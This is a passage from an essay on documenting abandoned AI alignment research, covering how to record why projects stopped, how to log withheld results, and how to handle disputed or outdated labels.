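Each column above is under 130 words. Someone who has just stopped a project could write one in an hour, since she still remembers most of it. A year later she would have to reconstruct it, and an outsider would need longer. At two hours an entry, the shallow review's roughly 70 agendas would take about 140 hours every year, and the reviewers expect the field to outgrow a list made by hand.

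An hour spent writing the record can save months of wasted work, but for someone else. Navaie describes the same difficulty with the eight principles. A laboratory that follows them alone falls behind its competitors, so the pressure has to come from conferences, funders or regulators. Conferences can't help much with abandoned work, because nobody submits a paper about a project that stopped halfway through preparing its data. A funder could ask for the record before paying the last instalment of a grant. Employers could ask for it when a researcher changes teams, though they have less reason to publish it.

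Software could do some of the checking. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) uses a language model to find hedges, cautious words such as "might", in journal articles. A similar tool could flag a record that is worded more firmly than the paper behind it, but it would not catch a false reason for stopping the research.

People have many motives for leaving out the real reason they stopped. A researcher may not want to write that her colleague was hard to work with, that she had lost interest, or that her employer broke a promise. Former OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they criticized the company. If a record requires a reason, people will give polite ones, so it should accept "not stated", which is more informative than "changed priorities" from someone who is hiding a quarrel. The record can also include other people's accounts,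 under their names or, if necessary, anonymously.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle, for which Navaie proposes a practical measure. Researchers who withhold results because they might be dangerous would keep a public log of the category of material withheld, who approved withholding it and when they will review the decision. MIRI could have published such a log without describing any of its designs. Soares's account of 2020 already contains most of the other entries but lacks the conditions.

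Some labels will stay in dispute however carefully people fill them in. Marks and Nanda, for example, interpret the harmful-intent experiment differently. The record can include both readings, with names, as long as it gives the conditions fully enough for a reader to choose between them. Deciding who is right would take a committee, and researchers in a small field would soon tire of that. People can agree more easily on the kind of dead end than on a verdict, because the kind records only whether someone proved something, ran a test or stopped.

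The hardest problem to avoid is that labels go out of date. The 2024 Graveyard listed the Superalignment name, and two years later Anthropic's automated researchers were doing much of what that team had planned. A label can also become too weak. If a 2020 record had labeled debate a "negative result", it would now understate the part of the obstacle that Li and colleagues have since proved, though "impossible" would overstate the rest.

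A correction should be a new line with its own date and name, because overwriting the old label would hide that history. Not every record needs regular review, since the reopening condition shows what to watch for. An automated researcher could compare hundreds of these conditions with the present state of the field in an afternoon, but only for records that include them, and the Graveyard's records don't.
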